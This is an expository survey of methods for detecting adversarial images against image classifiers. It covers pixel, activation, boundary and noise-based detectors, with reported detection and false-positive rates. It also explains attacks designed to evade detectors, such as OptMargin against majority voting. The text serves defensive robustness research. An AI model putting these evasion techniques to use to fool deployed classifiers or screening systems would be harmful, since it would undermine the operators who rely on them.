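Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, built the simplest version, a separate network that receives only the pixels. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with FGSM and a targeted variant of it. The attacks cut the image classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 2.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 15.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.8% to 24.5% on SVHN. On all three datasets, the detector recognised at least 99% of the clean test images and nearly all of the attacked ones. Gong and colleagues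 also tried to disguise adversarial images from the detector and failed, but better attacks soon succeeded.

Across the experiments, the detection rate was always close to either 100% or zero. This suggests that the detector had learned one trait shared by all the images from a given attack. For FGSM, an obvious candidate is that almost every pixel value changes by exactly ε.

Fractional pixel values may also have helped the detector. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, ε was 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or 7.65 steps of an 8-bit file, and Gong and colleagues do not mention rounding. But fractions cannot be the whole explanation, because the same detector caught only 0.3% of the images made with ε = 0.01, which is also a fractional number of steps (2.55).

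Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added a class for adversarial images to the classifier itself instead of adding a second network. A digit classifier then has eleven outputs rather than ten. The defender trains an ordinary classifier, attacks it to obtain adversarial versions of the training images, and trains a new classifier on the clean and adversarial images. Each training batch is two thirds clean and one third adversarial. The loss for each image is the usual classification loss, −log Fₖ(x), where k is the true digit for a clean image and the extra class for an adversarial one.

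Grosse and colleagues' two main attacks were FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which makes large changes to the few pixels with the most influence on the target class. They ran the attacks on the new classifier and sorted the results into images it detected by putting them in the extra class, images it still labelled correctly, and errors. On MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.2, it detected 99.78% of the images and made errors on 0.02%. With JSMA, it detected 83.76% and made errors on 16.22%.

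The false-positive rate on MNIST was about 0.5%. However, this design alters the classifier itself, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Part of that loss is harmless because, after training on JSMA images, the classifier rejected many of the clean digits it would otherwise have mislabelled.

### Detectors that take the classifier's activations as input

Each layer of a classifier turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called activations. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to one of these layers. They first trained the classifier and froze its weights so that its answers could not change. They then trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, using the cross-entropy above.

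The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer network with 91.3% accuracy on clean images. Against FGSM and its iterated versions, the detector worked best on a middle layer, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full resolution of the image. For DeepFool, a later layer worked better. Detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that reduced it below 10%.

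These are accuracies on a test set that is half adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. Metzen and colleagues do not split the errors into missed attacks and false alarms. If the two were equally common, a detector with 90% accuracy would reject one clean image in ten.

On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, detection accuracy was at least 85% for all attacks but one. Against an iterated attack with an L2 budget of 400 on the 0–255 scale, the detector did no better than chance. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget is equivalent to changing every value by about one step. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised these images with 78% accuracy, so they did contain a detectable trace that the first detector's training had failed to find.

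Metzen and colleagues attribute the success of detection to the position of the classifier's boundary. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and the boundary may run close to this region and almost parallel to it. An attack then only has to push an image slightly out of the region, toward the boundary. A detector can learn to recognise these shifts if the attack chooses their directions in a regular way. An attack that varied its directions would be harder to learn.

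Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, also read the classifier's activations, but from late layers and in a much coarser form. Their hypothesis was that adversarial images switch on unusual combinations of units there. They compare each unit's activation with one or more thresholds, which turns a layer into a code c made up of a few possible values, in the simplest case 0 and 1. A support-vector machine, a method that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between two groups, then computes

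f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here the cᵢ are codes stored from training, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the group that cᵢ belongs to, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each stored code pushes the result toward its own group, with less effect the further it is from c. With a small σ, only very similar codes count, so the detector in effect matches c against stored examples. Lu and colleagues chose thresholds and a small σ partly to deprive attackers of useful gradients.

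*SafetyNet* did about as well on CIFAR-10 as Metzen and colleagues' network when both detectors were tested on the attack they had been trained on. DeepFool was harder to detect on ImageNet, probably because with 1,000 classes an image is usually close to a wrong class, so the attack can change the label without changing the activations much.

Lu and colleagues' most detailed figures come from a different task, in which a classifier judges whether a colour picture and its depth map show a real scene. They attacked both genuine and fake pairs and flagged an input if either of two detectors did. This caught 83.3% of the attacked genuine pairs and 90.4% of the attacked fakes. It also flagged 12.7% of the unattacked genuine pairs and 18.8% of the unattacked fakes, which is a high false-alarm rate for most services.

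*SafetyNet* also reports that adversarial images with a confident wrong label produce more unusual activations and are easier to detect than images just past the classifier's boundary. To catch the latter, it adds a rule that rejects an image when the classifier's second-highest probability is too close to its highest. That rule alone rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of clean ImageNet images. The difficulty of detecting low-confidence adversarial images may explain why *SafetyNet* did little better than chance in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where the CW attack ran at its lowest confidence setting.

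### A stronger attack that still ignores the detector

FGSM and JSMA were weak attacks even in 2017. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detectors of Gong, Grosse and Metzen and replaced those attacks with CW, which they also aimed only at the classifier.

The pixel-based designs worked well on MNIST. After training on CW images, Grosse and colleagues' extra class detected 98.5% of new ones, and the classifier labelled half of the remainder correctly. Gong and colleagues' network detected 98%. On CIFAR-10, however, a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false-positive rate. In the earlier example of a million images including 100 attacks, such a detector would reject about 400,000 clean images to stop 70 adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner write that neither group claimed its design worked on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection there against FGSM.

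In the same study, the detector that Metzen and colleagues had designed for CIFAR-10 caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against CW, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of adversarial images and rejected 28% of clean ones. They found the training difficult and very sensitive to its settings, so someone else might have done somewhat better. Metzen and colleagues had similar trouble with their undetected ImageNet attack.

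Perturbation size probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. Without a detector, the CW changes had an average L2 norm of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. If both figures use the usual 0–1 scale, a typical pixel value moved by about 19 of the 255 brightness steps on MNIST and by less than one step on CIFAR-10. MNIST's blank background probably contributed to the gap as well.

### What success against a fixed attack establishes

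For a given clean image x, a budget ε usually allows an enormous number of adversarial images. An attack picks one, A(x), and this is the only one of them used to train or test the detector. A high detection rate is therefore good evidence that the detector has learned some difference between clean images and this attack's images, but it is not evidence about the other adversarial images around x.

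A larger test set does not show how well a detector will handle other kinds of adversarial images. If a detector catches all of 10,000 adversarial test images, the defender can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about three in 10,000 images made by the same attack on the same classifier from similar pictures. It could still miss any number of images made by another attack, or by the same attack with a smaller perturbation budget, which is where Gong and colleagues' detector failed, at ε = 0.01. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for adversarial images of the kinds left out of its training.

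Based on their results, Gong and colleagues proposed in 2017 that clean and adversarial images are in effect two different datasets. Grosse and colleagues argued the same year that this has to be true, because if adversarial images followed the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would label them correctly.

A classifier errs when its output differs from an image's true label, which a defender screening images does not have. The adversarial images themselves could look almost exactly like clean ones. Classifiers also mislabel some clean images, so an error does not prove that an input came from a different distribution. Even if clean and adversarial images do have different distributions, these may overlap too much for any detector to sort individual images reliably.

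Grosse and colleagues supported their argument with a statistical test on whole batches of images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy between two batches X and Y:

MMD(X, Y) = max over f of [ average of f over X − average of f over Y ]

where f ranges over a family of smooth functions. If both batches come from the same source, no such function should have very different averages on them. On MNIST, 50 FGSM images were enough for the test to tell them from clean digits in all 200 trials, and 100 were enough for JSMA. With CW images, Carlini and Wagner found no significant difference in batches of 100 digits, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They took this as a sign that statistical tests would need major changes to detect adversarial images.

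That reading is too pessimistic for MNIST, where their own trained detectors caught about 98% of CW images when examining them one at a time. The images clearly differed from clean ones, but the batch test was not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Neither a failed test nor a successful one is therefore a reliable guide to adversarial images in general, because each result describes a particular detector facing a particular attack.

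### Trained detectors in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 designs are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still train detectors on labelled attacks. Many no longer train them directly on raw pixels or activations. Some, for instance, measure how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class and train a simple classifier on the distances.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses input from models that handle both images and text to train a separate detector for each of five attacks, including PGD, CW and AutoAttack (a standard set of several strong attacks). On one dataset, the AUC for PGD and AutoAttack was between 0.978 and 0.990, depending on the underlying model. *NCCR* (2025) reports similar AUCs, from 0.983 to 1.000, for classifiers trained and tested on PGD. Its classifiers performed only modestly on JSMA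 images unless they were trained on that attack.

These figures are far above what the 2017 designs achieved against CW on CIFAR-10, but they do not determine the detection rate at 1% false positives. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.989 would mean catching about 82% of adversarial images at that rate. In the worst case, the detector would catch none, because the AUC would also be 0.989 if 1.1% of clean images scored higher than every adversarial image and the rest scored lower.

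Other recent detectors train only on clean images. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach small networks to several layers of a frozen classifier, much as Metzen and colleagues did. They train these networks to pull the activations of each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart, so that an image drifting from one class toward another is easier to detect. The best version then uses support-vector machines at several layers to test whether the image fits the clusters.

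That version reached an average F1 score of 90.1% against PGD, CW and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, photographs of mammals and a small part of ImageNet. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that rejects every image has an F1 of 66.7%, so only scores above that indicate useful detection. Individual scores ranged from 73.4% to 99.4%, and PGD images were mostly easier to detect than the others. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of attack, budget, classifier and dataset. A defender could do that only with labelled examples of the coming attack, so the reported scores depend on adversarial images even though the networks never train on them.

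## Detectors that measure the classifier's decision boundary around an input

A defender can judge whether an image lies close to the classifier's decision boundary by checking how often small alterations change its label. Closeness can be a sign of an attack, because some attacks, such as DeepFool and low-confidence CW, produce images just past the boundary. Boundary-measuring detectors assume that such images lie closer to the boundary than clean images usually do, and that crossing it in most directions leads back to the true class.

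### Majority voting and the OptMargin attack

In 2017 Cao and Gong proposed a defence called region classification. It draws random points from a small cube around the incoming image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If an adversarial image sits just past the boundary, most of the points should fall on the side of the true class.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) tested the majority-vote defence with 100 points per image. On their low-confidence CW images, the vote was right for 71% on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier labelled none correctly, and for 95% on MNIST. The vote did not improve accuracy on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, which was 16% with it and 17% without. FGSM makes its full allowed change in one step, so its images often land well beyond the boundary.

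He and colleagues then designed an attack on the vote, called OptMargin. It extends CW by requiring that shifted copies of the image also get a wrong label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′)), where ℓᵢ(x′) = max( Z_y(x′ + vᵢ) − max{Zⱼ(x′ + vᵢ) : j ≠ y}, 0 )

Here y is the true label, so each ℓᵢ is positive as long as the classifier labels copy i correctly. Nineteen of the shifts vᵢ point in random directions at right angles to one another. The twentieth is zero, which ensures that the unshifted image also fools the classifier. On CIFAR-10, each of the nineteen shifts moves a typical pixel value by 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, whereas the points in the vote differ from the image by at most 5.1 steps in any value. An image that is still misclassified after the shifts is therefore likely to be misclassified by the vote too.

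The majority vote labelled only 5% of OptMargin images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST. OptMargin needed only slightly larger changes to the images than low-confidence CW did. On CIFAR-10, the root mean square change rose from 0.82 steps for low-confidence CW to 1.13 for OptMargin. This measure, used by He and colleagues, is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and it gives the size of a typical change.

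### Measuring the boundary in 1,000 directions

A small cube around an image reveals little about the decision boundary beyond it, so Warren He and colleagues looked further out to see whether OptMargin images still had unusual surroundings.

For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose 1,000 random orthogonal directions out of a possible 3,072. They moved along each direction in increments of 2 steps (root mean square) and classified the image after each increment. When the label changed, they recorded the distance and the new class. On MNIST, they used all 784 dimensions and searched both ways along each.

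A measure called purity summarizes the recorded classes. The purity of the top k classes is the share of directions that lead first to one of the k most common classes. If 700 of the 1,000 directions led first to "deer", 150 to "dog" and 50 to "frog", the purities for k = 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90.

As the hypothesis predicts, the boundary around low-confidence CW images was very close in most directions, and the class beyond it was usually the original one. Clean images were farther from the boundary and, especially on MNIST, had a greater mix of neighbouring classes. OptMargin images were far enough from the boundary to survive the vote, but typically closer to it than clean images. On MNIST, OptMargin and clean images overlapped so much that no threshold on the minimum or median distance could separate them.

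He and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on the whole pattern. The network passes the distances, sorted from shortest to longest, through two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. It then combines the result with the first three purities to decide whether the image is adversarial. The table gives its error rates for normally trained classifiers.

| Dataset | Attack used for training | Clean images rejected | Low-confidence CW missed | OptMargin missed |
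|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Low-confidence CW | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-confidence CW | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

When its training included OptMargin images, the detector recognised most of the images that had defeated the vote. So the attack had changed the boundary pattern without making it look like a clean image's. A detector trained only on low-confidence CW images missed more than half of the OptMargin images, presumably because the boundary was much closer to the images it was trained on.

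The CIFAR-10 figures are based on little data. He and colleagues trained the detector on 350 pairs of clean and adversarial images and set aside 100 more for testing, from which they dropped misclassified clean images and failed attacks. The percentages are consistent with 95 remaining pairs, 8 false alarms and 5 missed attacks. With so few pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

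### Weak results on FGSM, and a high price per image

He and colleagues also trained a detector on FGSM images and tested it on new ones. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 20.0% of clean images and missed 32.9% of adversarial ones. In a preliminary experiment with 450 ImageNet photographs, these rates were 39% and 41%, little better than chance. The same method had error rates of only 4% and 3% on OptMargin images from ImageNet.

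Pixel-dependence detectors, by contrast, catch FGSM images far more easily than low-confidence CW images. In He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM changed images about ten times as much as low-confidence CW did. A larger change disturbs the pixels more, but it can also move the image so far past the classifier's decision boundary that the region around the image looks normal.

The other drawback is time, because each direction needs a series of queries to the classifier. The search takes longest for clean images, whose boundary is farther away. The slowest measurements, for clean images on a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, took around 70 seconds per image on a 2016 graphics card. At that speed, one card would need more than two years to screen a million images. He and colleagues suggest using fewer directions, which should work as long as the sample still captures the overall distribution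 of distances.

### Clean images are near the boundary too

An attack algorithm is much better than random directions at finding the nearest point on the boundary, and several detectors attack every incoming image. As Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) explain in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, these detectors count the steps that a second attack needs to change the label, or measure how much it has to change the image. They classify an image as adversarial if the attack needs too few steps or too small a change.

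Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use the opposite rule and reject an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. They argue that clean images in high-dimensional spaces almost always have a boundary nearby, which is why adversarial images exist. An attack that follows gradients reaches this boundary quickly, whereas random noise rarely does. A clean image should therefore keep its label under random noise but lose it within a few steps of an attack, and their detector checks for both properties.

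The two rules can't both be right about the same images. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used DeepFool to measure the distance from each image to the nearest boundary, for PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Clean images were slightly closer to the boundary, with an average L2 distance of 0.27, compared with 0.37 for adversarial images. On the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, the label changed on average 43% of the way along, and PGD continued past the boundary for the rest of the distance. The first half of the hypothesis is therefore false for this attack.

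There is better evidence that an adversarial image's true class lies just across the boundary. Roth and colleagues plotted the classifier's average output around clean and adversarial images and found that the adversarial image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. Consistent with this, Morimoto and colleagues attacked images that were already adversarial, pushing each one away from its wrong label until the label changed, and found that the new label was the true one in at least 91% of cases across seven untargeted attacks and three image datasets. Even images made by LocalSearch, which alters a few pixels at a time without using gradients and tends to finish relatively far from the boundary, mostly returned to their true class.

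### Why the side of the boundary matters more than the distance

Geometry explains how two images equally far from the boundary can react differently to noise. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random step goes straight toward or away from the boundary, which for CIFAR-10 is about 1/55. If the boundary were flat, half of all random directions would never cross it, and the other half would typically need steps dozens of times longer than the direct route.

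He and colleagues saw something else around low-confidence CW images, where nearly every direction soon reached the true class. A flat boundary can't produce that, but a curved one can. Suppose an adversarial image lies a distance δ past the boundary, and the boundary bends around the wrong class with average curvature m. A random step of length s then lands back in the true class if, approximately,

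s·c + ½ms² > δ

where c, usually about 1/√n in size, is the part of the direction that points toward the boundary. It can be positive or negative. For a clean image at the same distance on the other side, the condition for leaving the true class is

s·c − ½ms² > δ

The curvature term has the opposite sign. It helps noise push the adversarial image back across the boundary and helps keep the clean image on its own side. Because c is so small, even slight curvature can outweigh it once the step is long enough.

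Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured both the boundary's distance from clean images and its curvature. For each of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well. In a normally trained network, even the change needed to reach the boundary in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. Clean images therefore have a boundary close by in many directions, though 50 is a small number compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. At boundary points near clean images, normally trained networks also tended to have the average curvature that the inequalities require, with the boundary bending away from the clean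 image and around the wrong class.

### A test with random noise

Roth and colleagues turned the cone around an adversarial image into a detector that needs neither a search for the boundary nor a second attack. It adds random noise to the incoming picture and watches how the logits shift. Let y be the label the classifier gives the picture and z any other class. The test computes

g(z) = average over noise η of [ Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η) ] − [ Z_z(x) − Z_y(x) ]

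The quantity g(z) is the amount by which class z gains on the current label when noise is added. Some gain is normal because noise makes the classifier less certain, and the usual amount differs between pairs of classes. The defender therefore measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gain on clean training images for each pair of classes, and standardises the gain as (g(z) − μ)/σ. The detector rejects the image if this value exceeds the pair's threshold for any z.

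Suppose "gibbon" leads "panda" by 2 without noise and by an average of 0.5 with it, so panda has gained 1.5. If panda usually gains 0.3 on clean gibbon pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised value is 3, which is suspicious even if every noisy copy is still labelled "gibbon". The test can therefore catch images that majority voting misses, since voting only works if the label changes. When Roth and colleagues added noise to PGD images, the true class gained on the others but never became the most probable one.

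Against PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues' test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of adversarial images on three classifiers, with false-positive rates from 0.2% to 1.4%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% on five classifiers and rejected at most 1.9% of clean images. It was less accurate against CW images on CIFAR-10, detecting 91.6% of them at a false-positive rate of 4.8%, with thresholds calibrated on PGD images.

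These figures are much better than those He and colleagues reported, and they come from much larger samples, though *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) soon described how an attacker who knows about the test could evade it. The test also requires less computation. The full version classifies 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise and takes a majority vote over the results. A version that used fewer copies and only the best type and strength of noise was about ten times faster and nearly as accurate.

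The test needs the classifier's logits, which a commercial service may not reveal. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a noise-based detector designed to need only the labels and confidence scores that such a service returns, so a third party could run it without access to the model or its training data.

### Comparing the classifier with a second one

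A defender can also move the boundary instead of the image. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021), Tian, Zhou and colleagues assume that adversarial images lie near strongly curved parts of the classifier's boundary and that clean images lie away from them. A small shift of the boundary in those parts can change an adversarial image's label but should leave a clean image's label unchanged.

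The sensitivity inconsistency detector uses a second classifier whose decision boundary differs slightly from the first's. This classifier has the same structure as the first, plus an initial layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail, and gives the resulting parts different weights. It is trained on the same task using these altered images, so it should agree with the first classifier on most clean images. The detector compares the two classifiers' outputs for an image and rejects the image if they differ by more than a threshold.

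The defender has to train an extra network, but screening an image then takes only one additional pass through it, while the other probes need hundreds or thousands of queries. The design assumes that the attacker targets only the first network. An attack that targets both removes the disagreement between them, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses* used such an attack to defeat the detector.

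The premise about clean images is also hard to reconcile with the later measurements. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is close to clean images in many directions, and that it is more curved there than between pairs of clean images. If the detector works, it may be because clean images are on the side of the boundary where a small shift does less harm, and probably not because they are far from curved boundaries.

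### Bending the boundary on purpose

The probes so far depend on the shape that ordinary training gives the boundary. In *Small-Perturbation Adversarial Example Detection via Proactive Decision Boundary Bending*, Mu, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the classifier to give the boundary a shape more useful for detection. They target attacks that make very small changes, which leave few traces in the pixels.

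During training, the defender uses perturbed examples to bend the classifier's decision boundary in a chosen way. When an image arrives, the detector uses projections to measure whether the boundary near it is concave or convex, which distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones. The method is meant to make the sign of the curvature term in the inequalities above easier to determine. Mu and colleagues report that it detects small perturbations better than earlier methods did and detects larger ones at high rates.

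The price is that the defender has to retrain the classifier, which screening is usually meant to avoid.

Training can probably shape the boundary to this extent. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature far more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from clean images and flattened it. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) varied the share of units switched off at random during training and estimated how much boundary the resulting networks had. Among convolutional networks, the more accurate ones had less. A defender who retrains a classifier should therefore expect to recalibrate any detector that measures its boundary.

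It is harder to predict whether a given change will help. On a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, He and colleagues' detector made fewer errors than on the normal one, rejecting only 3.6% of clean images and missing 1.2% of OptMargin images. By the curvature argument, the hardened classifier's flatter boundary should have made adversarial images less sensitive to noise and so harder to detect. The researchers had no conclusive explanation, but noted that clean images were farther from the boundary on the hardened classifier, which may have made the contrast clearer.

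### Attacks that go well past the boundary

An attacker can move an image well past the boundary by running CW with a high confidence parameter κ. He and colleagues did this with κ = 40, and the attack succeeded every time on the normal CIFAR-10 classifier, with a typical change of 2.86 steps per pixel value.

They then left these images out of the boundary measurements because the changes were larger and the attack often failed on hardened classifiers. This is a serious omission for the normal CIFAR-10 classifier, where the attack never failed and its changes were only about a third as large as those of FGSM, which the study did include. Cao and Gong had suggested that other methods could catch high-confidence images. Lu and colleagues found that a confident wrong label comes with more unusual activations, which gives this suggestion some support, but following it means adding a second detector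 alongside the boundary detector.

Yu and colleagues intended their step count, the number of steps an attack needs to change an image's predicted class, as a second detector alongside the noise test. When they modified an attack on ImageNet images so that the results resisted noise, the images moved deep into the wrong class, and a further attack needed many more steps to move them out. The noise test alone no longer separated these images from clean ones, but the step count did for most of them.

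The combined detector still struggles with adversarial images that lie far past the decision boundary. Against attacks that ignored the detector and had a perturbation budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, it caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images at a false-positive rate of 5%. With a budget of 0.1, which visibly distorts many pictures, it caught 89.6% of PGD images but only 57.0% of CW images. Clean images vary widely in how they respond to noise and in how many steps an attack needs to change their label, so the defender has to set generous thresholds to avoid rejecting them. The high limit on steps also makes screening slow, at about five seconds for a clean ImageNet picture.

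## Tests on attacks, images and networks the detector was not trained on

Most of the detection rates so far come from detectors trained or tuned on the same attack they were tested on. A real defender does not choose the attack. The tests below differ from training in the strength or kind of attack, the source of the images, or the classifier being protected. The attacker usually still ignores the detector.

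*NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but doesn't call the result attack-agnostic, because the detector was trained on every attack in the test. For a stricter test, it trains the detector on white-box attacks, which have full access to the classifier, and tests it on black-box attacks, which don't, and then does the reverse. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector based on image features, is likewise trained on one attack at a time and tested on others.

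### Weaker versions of a familiar attack

Gong and colleagues trained their pixel-based detector on FGSM images at ε = 0.03. It caught every FGSM image at 0.1 and 0.3 but missed nearly all of them at 0.01. Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern with their activation-based detector, which generalized from small perturbations to larger ones from the same attack, but not from large to small.

The classifier with an extra class for adversarial images did better. Grosse and colleagues trained it on MNIST digits with ε = 0.275, and it detected 99.78% of adversarial images from a weaker attack with ε = 0.2. But 0.2 is almost three quarters of the training value, whereas Gong and colleagues tested at values as low as a third of theirs. Perturbations with ε = 0.2 or 0.275 are also easy to see on MNIST's black background.

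Training the detector on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier can also fail, because faint traces are hard to learn. This happened with an ImageNet attack that Metzen and colleagues' detector could not learn to detect.

### Attacks of a different kind

Gong and colleagues' detector was over 99% accurate on FGSM images after training on FGSM, but did badly on images from JSMA, the saliency-map attack. The reverse happened when it was trained on JSMA. JSMA concentrates its changes on a few pixels, so the two attacks alter images in very different ways. Training on both attacks brought accuracy above 99% on both, but this approach helps only with attacks the defender has thought of.

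On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues' detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but only 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool was 81% to 88% accurate on the four other attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, the DeepFool detectors transferred poorly and those trained on iterated attacks did better, so training on DeepFool, the attack that makes the finest changes, does not always give the best transfer.

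Transfer worked best between similar attacks, and a recent result fits that pattern. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* trains a detector on PGD and tests it on four other attacks. The detector did best on AutoAttack in most configurations and consistently well on MI-FGSM. Both attacks are fairly similar to PGD, since AutoAttack includes refined versions of it and MI-FGSM is an iterated FGSM with momentum.

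### SRM features and very small changes

SRM, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours and counts patterns in the errors, did well on the familiar attacks of 2018. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, tested it on newer attacks that change images less. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) looks for a change with a very small L2 norm. EAD, the elastic-net attack, also penalises the sum of the changes to all pixel values, and SparseFool alters only a few pixels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for SRM and their own detector, PACA. The tests used only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

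| Attack | SRM | PACA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| CW | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| EAD | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| SparseFool | 53.4% | 98.3% |

SRM's poor results here do not seem to come from unfamiliar attacks, since Chen and colleagues report transfer between attacks separately. In those transfer tests, SRM did even worse, with many results close to chance.

The DDN figure is hard to reconcile with Bonnet and colleagues' experiment, in which ordinary SRM, trained only on FGSM, caught 79.5% of DDN images at a 5% false-positive rate. Rounding may explain the difference, since Bonnet and colleagues used only whole-number pixel values. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the CW changes had an average L2 norm of 0.143. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a typical value moved by about a tenth of one brightness step, and rounding would erase most of the change. Attackers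 may therefore be unable to send some of the images that SRM missed.

PACA adds a second source of evidence, the classifier's low confidence in images just past its boundary. It sums the scores of two networks. One takes the pixels as input, and the other takes the gradient of −log F_y(x), where y is the predicted label. This gradient carries information about confidence. Removing the gradient network lowered accuracy on DDN from 91.5% to 76.2%, and removing the pixel network lowered accuracy on CW from 96.1% to 68.5%. PACA also transferred better than SRM, especially after training on SparseFool or EAD.

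### Sparse features in a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents a detector called SAEgis and changes the attack in some tests and the image source in others. SAEgis works inside a vision-language model, which represents an image as a series of tokens, each a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to encode each token with at most 64 of 32,768 features and to reconstruct the token from them. It trains on 500,000 ordinary samples and no attacks.

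The defender then needs some adversarial images, 100 in the main experiments, to find out which features respond to attacks. On an image x, feature i gets the score

scoreᵢ(x) = (its highest activation on any token) × log(1 + number of tokens on which it is active)

SAEgis keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. To screen an image, it computes the average number of these features active per token. The threshold is the 98th percentile of this average on 100 clean images, for a target false-positive rate of 2%.

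The version that averages the counts from three layers transferred well between attacks. With features chosen on an older attack, SSA-CWA, it caught 90% to 99% of images from two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. On one collection of photographs, an early layer alone caught 91% of M-Attack images using the SSA-CWA features, but a late layer alone caught only 35%. The late layer caught 95% when its features were chosen on M-Attack itself. Early layers respond to fine texture, which different attacks seem to disturb in similar ways. However, M-Attack and FOA-Attack are similar in design and activate almost the same features in the early layer, so testing on both is close to a single test of transfer.

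Changing the type of image had little effect on detection but greatly increased false positives. With features and threshold taken from medical images, the three-layer version caught every FOA-Attack image in that same collection of photographs, with a precision of 81.9%. The test set had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so the detector must have rejected about 22 of the clean ones, eleven times the target rate. A simpler method that compares the model's activations directly did worse, and in one transfer from medical images to photographs it rejected every image.

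A defender could reset the threshold using clean photographs, but the detector would then probably catch fewer adversarial images. Resetting would not always help. After one change of attack in the SAEgis experiments, the counts for clean and adversarial images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. No test changed both the attack and the image source at once, though a real attacker easily might.

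### Replacing the protected classifier

A service that upgrades its classifier also changes the activations that many detectors read. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, reuse the old detector by adapting its input. The detector condenses the activations at four depths of the classifier into four lists of 128 numbers, and learns how these lists relate to one another in clean and adversarial images. After an upgrade, the part that judges these relations stays fixed. The defender trains new layers to produce the lists, and a small network R to correct each one:

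ṽ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

Here v is the new classifier's list for a picture, and u is the old classifier's list for the same picture. The correction can change each number by at most 0.1, and it requires the service to keep running the old classifier.

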